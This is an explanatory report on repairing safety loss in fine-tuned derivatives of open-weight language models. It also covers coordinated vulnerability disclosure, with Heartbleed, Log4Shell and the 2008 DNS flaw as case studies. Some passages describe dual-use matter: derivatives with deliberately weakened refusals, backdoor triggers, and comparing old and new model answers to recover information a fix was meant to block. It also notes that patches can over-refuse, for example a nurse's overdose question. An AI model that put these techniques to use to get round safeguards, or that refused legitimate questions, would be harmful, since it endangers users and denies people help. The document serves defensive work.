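Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting change in weights to the next version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The combined model scored 43.2 percent on a Turkish knowledge test, the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model, while Llama 3.1 alone scored 27.7 percent. In Malagasy, the combined model scored 32.3 percent, against 30.8 for the fine-tuned 3.0 model. In Sinhala, it also scored 32.3, but Llama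 3.1 alone scored 33.0, so the owner of a Sinhala model could have just switched to the new version. These results are encouraging for an owner who wants to keep its work through an update, but the team measured only knowledge, so we don't know whether the combined models also kept the new version's safety behaviour.

The same paper also shows how badly transfer can fail when two versions are far apart. It tests five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, each fine-tuned on maths. The final snapshot scored 65.5 percent on school maths problems before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight change from fine-tuning the previous snapshot raised the score to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning the final snapshot directly. Adding the weight change from the earliest snapshot lowered the score to 19.6. All five snapshots had the same architecture and came from the same training run,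 so a common origin does not guarantee that a weight change will transfer.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used the idea to restore lost safety, with a method called RESTA. They took the difference in weights between Llama-2-7B-Chat and an unsafe version of the same model, and added half of it to versions fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and maths. Harmful answers fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percent on average in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent where fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The models stayed almost as good at their tasks.

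RESTA has done worse on models with more severe damage. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a single strength that would suit two owners. One had fine-tuned a model on harmful data, and the other had fine-tuned one to summarise conversations. Raising RESTA's strength increased the first model's safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 percent but cut the second model's summarising score from 50.4 to 6.3. A developer who recommends one g for a whole family of models faces the same trade-off. Owners could each choose their own g, but they would have to run tests to do so.

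### Other forms a fix can take

A full weight difference is as large as the model, around 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at the usual precision. An adapter can be far smaller, and the owner can detach it if something goes wrong.

In TRACE, a method from Li and colleagues, the developer trains one adapter for each base model and reuses it on every model fine-tuned from that base. To prepare the adapter for unseen models, they imitate what users might do. They train the base on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples so that it drifts a little, then freeze it and train the adapter to restore refusals and preserve ordinary answers. They repeat this many times so that the adapter is trained on both mild and severe damage.

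The team tested TRACE on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that they had fine-tuned on harmful data. Between 2 and 18 percent of these models' answers to harmful requests were safe before the patch, and 100 percent were afterwards. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with useful tasks, at least 94 percent of answers were safe after the patch, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models'. Attaching the adapter took about half a second per model.

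These results look almost too good, and the only useful tasks tested were summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving maths problems, none of which sound dangerous. An adapter that made a model refuse every alarming question, including a nurse's question about overdoses, could have scored just as well. Li and colleagues did not test finer judgements about what is safe or attacks designed to defeat the patch, leaving both to later work. They also designed TRACE for companies that fine-tune customers' models on their own servers and can attach the adapter themselves. With an open-weight model, every owner would have to attach it.

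Another option is retraining each damaged model briefly on a few safety examples. One such method, OneShot, took around ten seconds per model in the comparison by Li and colleagues. After OneShot, the models fine-tuned purely on harmful data gave safe answers between 2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the data. Someone also has to run the training on every derivative, which requires more memory and skill than loading a file.

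A prompt prefix can make a model safer without changing its weights. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained block of numbers that goes in front of every input and takes up the space of 50 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The numbers don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts them until the model answers more like a safer reference model. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix contained about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size. It reduced the paper's toxicity score by 69 percent and slowed the model by 2.5 percent. A standard adapter 200 times larger reduced the score by 73 percent but slowed the model by 24 percent. A much smaller adapter reduced toxicity exactly as much as the prefix, but slowed the model almost as much as the large adapter.

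Developers will rarely have just one flaw to fix, and prefixes combine poorly. In one test, Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for every prompt, and a toxicity prefix reduced that to 43 percent. When Arif and colleagues averaged this prefix with one trained against gender bias, the rate returned to 100 percent. Placing a second prefix after the first gave 83 percent, although the team describes simple concatenation as a way to combine patches in its conclusion. Training one prefix on both problems in turn, with some of the earlier examples mixed in, worked best and gave 58 percent. A developer may therefore have to retrain and reissue the whole prefix for each new flaw instead of sending out small additions. The team also trained each prefix for the specific model that would use it, so it is unclear how well one prefix would work across a family of derivatives.

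An external filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. It works with any model, including merges and models of unknown origin, because it does not change the weights. But it adds computation to every request, and anyone who runs the model without it gets no protection. Seth and colleagues included a filter in one of their case studies but did not report how much it contributed.

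| Fix | What the developer ships | What the owner must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | A file as large as the model | Add it to the weights and choose a strength | Storage, and testing to find the right strength |
| Detachable adapter | A small file for each base model | Load it with the model | Preparing it once per base, then about half a second per model for TRACE |
| Prompt prefix | About 200,000 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model | Put it in front of every input | 1.7 hours of training, then 2.5 percent slower answers |
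| Brief realignment training | Safety examples and a training script | Train every derivative | About ten seconds each for OneShot, plus suitable hardware |
| External filter | A separate program or model | Run it on all requests or answers | Extra computing for every request |

Owners can apply all of these fixes without their original fine-tuning data. The adapter looks like the most practical to distribute to a large family of models, because it is small and reversible. But Li and colleagues tested their adapter only on models they had fine-tuned themselves.

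### A trial on models from the public hub

Han and Takahashi tested an adapter on models that strangers had made and posted on Hugging Face. Their Safety Direction Adapter is built from measurements of the original model and needs no training. They gave that model harmful and harmless prompts and recorded each layer's activity at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction that shows roughly how the layer's activity shifts when a request is harmful. In small models, the adapter makes each layer's output 20 percent stronger along that direction. Finding the directions took a minute or two on one older graphics processor, and the same adapter fits any derivative with the same architecture.

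The researchers studied 14 small models in two families: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and eight relatives, and Qwen3-1.7B and four derivatives. They chose the derivatives partly for variety and for their informative model cards, so they were not a random sample of the hub. Some were built for coding or cybersecurity, and some had refusals that their makers had deliberately weakened. The tests used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. The researchers used about 60 percent of the prompts to build the patches and the rest to produce the reported scores.

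The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Original" is the developer's own model, and the other columns are averages over its derivatives.

| | Llama: original | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: patched | Qwen: original | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
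| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The Llama derivatives had lost 4.2 points on average, and the patch recovered 2.3 of them, or about 55 percent. The Qwen derivatives had lost 7.7 points and recovered 2.8, about 36 percent. Another version of the patch, built from the original model's own answers, recovered 60 percent on Llama and 26 percent on Qwen.

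The averages make the repair look more complete than it was. Fine-tuning had made the Qwen derivatives 20.1 points worse at answering harmless requests, and the patch made them another 1.9 points worse. It restored only 0.7 of the 9.2 points they had lost in knowledge and reasoning. The average rose because the patched models refused more harmful requests and cyberattack requests than even the original did.

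On Llama, the patch did repair refusals. Fine-tuning had lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.9 points, and the patch raised them by 8.5, to above the original model's level. The patched models answered harmless requests slightly less often than before the patch, though still slightly more often than the original, and recovered none of their lost knowledge. The original Llama scored only 16.9 on knowledge and reasoning, so that test is not a sensitive measure of damage in such small models.

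Two of the eight Llama relatives also account for nearly all of the family's average loss. One, the version from before the developer trained the model to follow instructions, scored 15.5 points below the original, and the other scored 14.3 points below. The remaining six lost about 0.6 points on average, and two of them scored higher overall than the original. The patch lowered the average scores of three models, including both of these, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

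One cause of the side effects was the choice of harmless prompts used to find the direction. Han and Takahashi had drawn them from tests of over-caution and general ability, and suspected that this pulled the patched models away from doing well on such tests. When they used everyday instructions instead on one of the three models that had got worse, its average went from a 1.8-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. A Qwen derivative's gain rose from 0.2 points to 2.8, though it gained less on harmful requests. They tried the new prompts on only these two models, both chosen because the patch had worked poorly on them.

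Larger models benefited less. The team patched four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B at twice the strength. The 8B models had lost 6.0 points on average and recovered 0.6. They gained 1.3 points on refusing harmful requests and 3.9 on refusing cyberattack requests, but lost 4.4 on answering harmless ones. The 27B models gained 5.6 points on refusing harmful requests and 3.1 on refusing cyberattack requests, but lost 7.6 on answering harmless ones and 2.5 on knowledge and reasoning. Their overall average fell by 0.4 points, so the patch made them slightly worse by the team's measure.

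The adapter did not clearly beat older methods either. On the small Llama derivatives, the adapter and RESTA both raised the average by 2.3 points. The adapter gained more on harmful requests (8.5 points against 5.9) but lost 2.1 points on harmless ones, where RESTA gained 1.6. SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, gained 5.8 points on harmful requests but lost 13.8 on harmless ones, and its average fell by 2.4. The adapter's main advantage over RESTA is that it is small and easy to remove.

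All of these scores depend on how three language models judged the answers. All three agreed on only 22.4 percent of about 276,000 judgements, and the researchers used the majority verdict. For some groups of models, relying on a single judge would have turned a gain on harmful requests into a loss. Some verdicts changed from unsafe to safe even though the opening of the answer was almost identical. Han and Takahashi did not have people label a sample for comparison, and they describe the size of the gains as only a rough guide. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence.

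The researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the patch, or try one model family's patch on another. They built and tested the patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar requests. Every model also ran with the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, and an owner's setup might lack these. The study did not cover people who can alter the weights, although every owner of an open-weight model can do that. Published safety patches can also inform attempts to weaken safety, so the researchers plan to release theirs in stages, with a misuse review.

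### Testing each patched derivative

The owners of the three Llama derivatives could not have learned from their model cards that the patch would make their models worse. Han and Takahashi found that the safety notes on model cards were a poor guide to which models would benefit. How far a model's internal refusal direction had moved from the original's did not predict this either. They recommend testing a model with and without the patch before releasing it for any serious use.

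A single benchmark can misrepresent how safe a fine-tuned model is. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on medical data and found that it refused 79.5 percent of harmful requests in one standard test and 22.1 percent in another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama of the same size, fine-tuned on maths, was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. An upstream developer who published only one of these tests could wrongly persuade an owner that a model needed no repair, or that a repair had worked.

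The automatic judge can be wrong too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. Some then answered safety questions the same way. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. An owner who trusted that score would try to restore refusals in a model that had actually lost the ability to hold a conversation. The team recommends checking whether the answers are coherent before interpreting the safety score. External filters need the same check, since some use classifiers like Llama Guard.

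Standard tests can miss the harm that matters most to a particular owner. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But on prompts that encouraged unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. A weight patch raised the general refusal rate to 93.5 percent, higher than before fine-tuning, but biased justifications still appeared in 91.7 percent of answers to the lending prompts. A bank that ran only the general test would have concluded that the patch had solved the problem. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran lowered the share of biased answers to 83.3 percent, which is still far too high for a lender.

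A safety score also doesn't measure whether the model can still do its job. One method that Seth and colleagues tried reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took the Llama fine-tuned for maths and applied SafeLoRA, which removes the parts of a fine-tuning change that appear to conflict with safety. The settings that gave the fewest harmful answers reduced them from 6.9 to 2.5 percent, but also reduced maths accuracy from 68.5 to 49.7 percent. With other settings, harmful answers were 3.2 percent and accuracy was 67.8 percent. Most owners would prefer the second result, but they could find it only by testing both safety and maths.

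The owner has to test the model as it will run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's safety can change with its inference mode, even though its weights stay the same. Qwen3, for example, can work through a problem at length before answering or answer straight away, and a patch tested in one mode may behave differently in the other.

An upstream developer can do much of the preparation by publishing a test kit with the patch. For a flaw that makes a model give dangerous medical advice, the kit could contain requests that expose the flaw, reworded versions of them, and harmless medical questions that the model should still answer. The developer has never seen the owner's work, so the owner would add a sample of it, such as a few hundred past questions from patients, and run everything with and without the patch.

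## Deciding whom to tell before the flaw is public

A test kit contains requests that expose the flaw, so anyone who gets it early could misuse it. The same is true of a software patch. Before publishing either, the upstream maintainer must decide whom to tell first. Companies with advance notice can have their updates ready on the day attackers learn of the flaw, but each company that knows might leak it while most owners still have nothing to install. An agreement to keep a flaw secret until fixes are ready is called an embargo.

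### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose that each party has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret during the embargo, whatever the others do. Each then has a 99 percent chance of keeping it, and for n parties:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each party independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the flaw, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18 percent with 20 parties and about 95 percent with 300. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* makes the same calculation for parties that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking.

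| Parties that know | Chance of a leak at 1 in 100 each | Chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,643 | Over 99.9% | 81% |

The last row is the number of vendors that CERT/CC notified about Log4j, and it is reasonably certain that it missed some.

The length of the embargo matters as much as the number of parties told. If each party had a 1 percent chance of leaking per week, 20 parties would have an 18 percent chance of a leak in one week and a 55 percent chance in four. CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable protection than a small group, because a coordinator often can't reach every affected vendor without telling many people. It also warns against rushing, since users lose trust in a vendor that releases a faulty patch.

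Real leaks are not independent. If 300 companies read about a flaw on one private mailing list, a single break-in at the list exposes all of them. If the secret could escape only that way, the total risk would be the risk of that one break-in. But a "party" may be a company where dozens of people know about the flaw, and some companies are much more careful than others. CERT/CC admits that the chance of a leak is hard to measure, so the table is better for comparing plans than for predicting what will happen.

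A maintainer may also fail to notice a leak. NTIA (2015), a draft from a working group convened by a US government agency, distinguishes between an intact embargo, a public leak, and a silent leak, in which attackers know about the flaw but defenders think it is still secret. The group considered a silent leak worse than a public one, after which everybody at least knows to hurry.

### Heartbleed: a week's notice for some and none for others

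Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the Heartbleed flaw in March 2014. Durumeric and colleagues date the discovery to 21 March, the day Google patched its own servers. The Illawarra Mercury, an Australian newspaper, reported that Google may have known earlier. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, learned of the flaw privately and patched on 31 March. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, at least 11 days after the discovery, and said it had already notified some infrastructure providers.

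On 2 April Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, independently found the same flaw, and it told Finland's national cyber security centre the next day. Akamai, another large network company, patched on 4 April, and Facebook also had advance notice. It is still unclear who told these companies. Google declined to comment. Akamai first named the OpenSSL team as its source, then withdrew the claim when the team denied it.

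OpenSSL told Red Hat about the flaw late on 6 April. Red Hat is a Linux distributor, an organisation that packages Linux with programs such as OpenSSL and sends updates to users. Early the next morning it emailed a private list of other distributors, giving no details but offering them to anyone who asked. Seifried (2014), a member of Red Hat's security team, wrote on a public mailing list that the plan was to keep the flaw secret until 9 April, so that everyone had at least two days to prepare.

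The embargo lasted only a few more hours. Later on 7 April the Finnish centre passed Codenomicon's report to OpenSSL, which released version 1.0.1g that day. Seifried suspected the team had decided that if two groups had found the flaw, attackers probably had too. The embargo ended because a second group found the flaw 12 days after Google patched its servers, not because anyone had leaked anything.

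Ubuntu, Cisco, Juniper, Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business learned of Heartbleed when the public did. Ubuntu's users normally get OpenSSL from Ubuntu, which could not start preparing its update until attackers also knew about the flaw. Even being on Red Hat's list didn't help much. Perez (2014), a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, described colleagues building updates as fast as they could after the release while he was still trying to find out how serious the flaw was.

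About 22 hours after the release, an outside scan of the 10,000 most popular websites found 630 still vulnerable, including Yahoo, then the fourth most popular site. By then potential attackers were scanning too. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that poor coordination had delayed repairs. They did not compare similar companies that did and didn't get advance notice, so the length of the delay is uncertain. For the biggest sites, the delay was probably a day or two at most, since all but five of the top 100 were safe within 24 hours.

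Security specialists disagreed about whether Google had behaved badly. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told the Illawarra Mercury that it was unethical to tell friends before telling OpenSSL. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and doubted that 11 more days mattered for a flaw already two years old. Durumeric and colleagues checked traffic records from four sites and found no attacks before the release, which supports Gray's view of the delay. But that finding doesn't justify leaving out Ubuntu, which could have protected far more owners than Facebook.

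Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre said that even if the details had to stay secret, someone could have told vendors that something major would happen on 7 April. Such a warning lets a company have staff ready and gives an attacker very little useful information.

### Log4Shell: the repair was public before the warning

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the Log4j flaw and an example attack. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many products used Log4j. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Apache planned instead to develop a patch as quickly as possible.

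Apache's volunteers work in public, and from 29 November they discussed the repair in pull requests (proposed code changes) that anyone could read. One was titled "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI", which identified both the lookup feature at fault and the kind of server an attacker could use. The team added the repair to the main code on 5 December and the next day marked a trial version for release, but published no security advisory with either.

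On 9 December the Alibaba engineer wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. Reports of real attacks soon appeared on Twitter. Apache released version 2.15.0 on 10 December, earlier than planned, and vendors had to start updating their products while attacks were under way.

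A published fix reveals the flaw because anyone can compare the old code with the new. A reader who saw OpenSSL's new length check could infer that the old version accepted messages with a false length, and try sending one. BoundaryX's post analysed the trial version of Log4j, so the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw from the published fix. The board could not confirm this, and BoundaryX did not answer its questions.

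The public code seems to have attracted little attention at first. The only earlier activity the Board found was over two days from 1 December, and it looked like somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's example. But Apache could not count on the code going unnoticed for ten days. It could have denied attackers a head start, without telling any vendor in advance, by writing the repair privately and publishing it with the advisory. Vendors would still have had no time to prepare before the flaw became public.

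### The 2008 DNS repair: a large embargo that mostly held

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. A computer usually asks a DNS server to look up a name, and that server asks others. Each question carries an identification number between 0 and 65,535, and the server accepts an answer only if the number matches. An attacker could try to guess the number by sending forged answers before the real one arrived.

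After a failed attempt, attackers normally had to wait, because the server stored the real answer and did not look it up again for a while. Kaminsky's attack avoided the wait by requesting a new, random name in the same domain each time. The forged answers included an extra record with a false address for the site the attacker was targeting, and the server stored that too. One correct guess could therefore send a bank's customers to a fake website.

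The flaw was in the design of DNS, so products from many competing companies had it. The vendors had to release their patches together, or the first patch would have drawn attention to the flaw in everyone else's products. Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, who had long maintained the most widely used DNS server, invited engineers to a meeting at Microsoft on 31 March. Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and OpenDNS took part. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, some people flew there without knowing what the bug was.

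CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors in two rounds. According to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), the first message contained no details and asked only which vendors had written their own DNS software. The second explained the flaw and the timetable. CERT/CC encrypted its correspondence with the vendors. On 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting, the vendors released their patches together.

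The patch made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for network traffic. Before, many servers picked one port at startup and kept using it. A forged answer now had to match both the identification number and the port, which was one of about 16,000, so the attacker had to guess one combination in about a billion instead of one in 65,536.

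This patch also hid the flaw. Random ports make other attacks harder besides Kaminsky's, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein had used them in his own DNS software years earlier as a general precaution. Someone who studied the patch could see that guessing had become a concern, but not how Kaminsky had got around the wait. In *An Astonishing Collaboration*, his own post reprinted by CircleID, Kaminsky called the fix a sledgehammer and explained that a blunt enough fix can hide a subtle bug. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about thirty days, until he gave the details at a conference in August.

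They kept quiet for 13 days. On 21 July a researcher known as Halvar Flake, who said he had done almost no work on network protocols, published a guess at the flaw after reading an introductory text on DNS. The security firm Matasano then confirmed it on its blog. Thomas Ptacek, one of the firm's principals, had heard the details from Kaminsky himself, according to techpartner.news. Matasano quickly removed the post, which it said it had published by mistake, but copies had already spread. natron (2008), a contributor to a security mailing list, judged that Flake had been close and that Matasano had filled in the missing part.

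Attack software was publicly available on 23 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. Many owners had not finished patching. In one group of servers that Faber tracked, 62 percent were vulnerable when measurement began in July, and the share fell by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a week. The leak shortened the quiet period that Kaminsky had wanted for these owners by around two weeks.

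Faber concluded that the long private stage had added only minimal risk, but one success is weak evidence of low risk. With 150 parties, the chance of no leak is 86 percent if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, and still 22 percent if each has a 1 in 100 chance. Bruce Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, was surprised that the secret had lasted so long and felt sure that it had reached criminals before 21 July, though he offered no evidence. If he was right, this was a silent leak. Even so, almost every major vendor had a patch available by the time of the public leak, so the embargo had served its main purpose.

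### What FIRST and CERT/CC advise

CERT/CC recommends telling people in stages, according to what they can do with the information. Whoever writes the original patch should hear early because everyone else has to wait for it. Owners and the vendors that will add the patch to their products can hear later. The DNS repair followed this order, and CERT/CC's first message also identified the relevant vendors without revealing details of the flaw.

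FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends giving vendors a reasonable period to investigate and prepare fixes, unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it. The parties should agree on the timetable early and communicate securely. If several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead. Heartbleed had no lead coordinator, and Google, OpenSSL, Red Hat and the Finnish centre each told different people.

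FIRST also suggests that groups that share secrets could expel members that leak. That threat can backfire because, according to NTIA, fast vendors may hold back finished patches for fear of being left out of the next embargo, so everybody waits for the slowest. At the time, OpenBSD, which makes a free operating system, refused to wait for embargoes.

Deciding which large owners to tell early is harder. CERT/CC sees a case for including infrastructure and service providers when they can reduce the danger before a patch exists, especially if the flaw affects the systems that deliver the patch. But it asks what criteria a coordinator would use to choose which providers to notify. NTIA's group proposed writing the criteria down and perhaps publishing them. For Heartbleed, a rule such as "distributors that supply OpenSSL to many others" would have included Ubuntu and given a reason for leaving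 out Facebook.

FIRST and CERT/CC both expect some embargoes to fail. FIRST advises vendors to respond to an early leak with an interim advisory and whatever temporary protection they have, even if it makes the product work less well. CERT/CC says that once it becomes too complicated to track who knows what, the coordinator may as well disclose the flaw publicly.

### Where to report a flaw in a model

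This system already works for a bug in the program that opens model files, because the bug is an ordinary software flaw and the program has a maintainer. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous answers has a harder time knowing whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four of them, which accept reports only about those companies' own systems. The other eight accept reports about any AI system.

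| Body | Reports accepted | Required fields | Shares or coordinates reports with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents | 15 | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | Yes |
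| AI Incident Database | All of these | 7 | No |
| AIAAIC, a public register of AI harms | All of these | 9 | No |
| OECD's AI incident monitor | All of these | 7 | Yes |

An incident has already caused harm, while a hazard is a set of conditions that could cause it. The distinction matters when a model gives bad medical advice without any attacker, because CERT/CC, which has the most experience with embargoes, may not count that as a vulnerability. A database that only records reports can be used to warn the public, but not to arrange a joint repair. The survey does not cover any channel run by Meta or Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models.

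Some flaws affect many models, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' systems. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports to competitors, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each company. Many researchers did not know these reporting channels existed, and few AI researchers knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has made the flaw public or is about to, although a coordinator needs to know that before planning an embargo.

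The team's system, FLARE-AI, produces one report that can go to many recipients. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material because even possessing it may be illegal. The finder then completes at least six fields, and the software turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send it to. The finder can choose among them or just download the file. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

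FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on the proposal in *In-house Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025). Its designers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, and several of those organisations have agreed to connect to it. The designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work, so a report about a base model could reach the model's developer without reaching anyone who had built on the model.

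Making a report easy to distribute also makes it easier to leak. If a finder sends an unrepaired flaw to 30 recipients and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 26 percent. For a flaw that attackers could use, it would be safer to send the full report only to the developer and one coordinator, and let the coordinator decide who else to tell. Databases can receive the report after the fix is out.

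### Whether secrecy helps when anyone can study the weights

An embargo gains time only if attackers would not find the flaw on their own. NTIA's group argued that secrecy is worth less effort when attackers are likely to discover the same flaw, or another that serves them equally well. Open weights make both more likely, because anyone can put millions of questions to a downloaded copy and examine its internals. The developer has no record of this testing, so it would rarely notice if the flaw leaked without becoming public.

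A long embargo achieves little when the flaw is an ordinary failure to refuse. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can download a version without safeguards, so they don't need a secret prompt. Meanwhile, the owner of a customer-service model, who could have switched on a filter, isn't told about the flaw. It makes more sense to warn owners early, even before a full repair is ready, and leave the most effective prompts out of the warning.

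A backdoor is different because a stranger could test a model for years without typing the trigger phrase. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the phrase, but keeping it secret stops everyone else from using it while the developer prepares a fix. Secrecy becomes harder once the fix is released, because owners need the phrase to check that the fix worked. The developer could give the phrase to a few trusted testers, but the other owners would then have to rely on those testers' results.

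Publishing corrected weights reveals less at a glance than publishing corrected code, because nobody can read a change to billions of numbers as they could read the extra check in OpenSSL. But an attacker can ask the old and new models the same questions and look for answers that differ. If only the new model refuses questions about one chemical, the attacker learns which information the fix was meant to block and can still get it from the old model. This comparison would not easily expose a backdoor, since the two models might answer differently only when the attacker happened to use the trigger.

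A developer could copy Kaminsky and hide the repair in a broader update that changes how the model handles many sensitive subjects. That would make the comparison less informative. But broad changes are more likely to damage derivatives, and owners who did not know what the update was for would have less reason to hurry. The DNS vendors could at least tell their customers that the patch was urgent without saying exactly why.

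## Reaching the owners

Even after a fix is public, some owners may not know they need it. Heartbleed was in the news around the world in April 2014, but a scan on 24 April still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. Durumeric and colleagues used some of these machines to test whether messaging owners directly would get them to act.

The team first excluded devices whose owners probably could not patch them yet, which left 212,805 machines. WHOIS, a public directory of who runs which part of the internet, listed 4,648 email addresses for reporting problems with them. Amazon and RIPE, a European internet registry, each accounted for about 30,000 machines that they did not run directly, so the team excluded those and emailed the contacts for the remaining 150,000 or so.

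The researchers split the contacts at random into two waves. The first wave received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide. The second wave served as the control group until it received the same email on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first wave had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 percent of the second.

The paper calls this a 47 percent increase because the 12.7 percentage point gap is 47 percent of 26.8. Of every 100 contacts emailed, about 27 would have begun to patch within eight days anyway, 13 more began because of the email, and 60 had still not begun.

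"Begun" meant that a contact had patched at least one machine. The average contact had about 32 vulnerable machines, and one that patched a single machine counted the same as one that patched them all. A later figure from the trial, 57 percent, is also the share of contacts that had patched at least one machine. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of such efforts, incorrectly gives it as the share of machines patched.

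Both waves reached that 57 percent within a couple of weeks of their emails. By then everyone had been told, so the trial cannot show whether the emails led to additional repairs or just sped up repairs that would have happened anyway.

Seventeen contacts answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed and had done some patching. Most often, they had missed the machines on the list or did not control them directly. The list was the useful part of the email for these contacts. More than 77 percent of contacts in the first wave never replied, but 59 percent of those who didn't reply had patched something within three weeks, so a lack of replies does not mean a notice has failed.

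### Trials with less famous flaws

Heartbleed's fame may have made people unusually willing to act, but later trials used faults that few people had heard of. In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues emailed the owners of more than 20,000 websites. Some sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Others had left their source code folder open to the public, which could expose passwords. In *Make Notifications Great Again* (2017), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues sent notifications about nameservers that let anyone change where a domain name leads.

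In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues contacted 4,594 owners of German websites that used Google Analytics, which measures visitor traffic, without setting it to shorten visitors' IP addresses. A German court had ruled that this broke privacy law. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial of notices to websites hosting PDF files that lure readers to malicious pages. Both trials had a control group that was notified only later.

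| Fault | What the researchers counted | Fixed if told | Fixed if not told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | Contacts that patched at least one machine | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Exposed source code | Websites | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |
| Outdated WordPress | Websites | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 points |
| Open nameservers | Contacts, leaving out those no email reached | 14.2% and 18.4% | 5.0% | 9.2 and 13.3 points |
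| Google Analytics setting | Website owners | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47.4 points |
| Clickbait PDFs | Files | 29.6% | 6.1% | 23.5 points |

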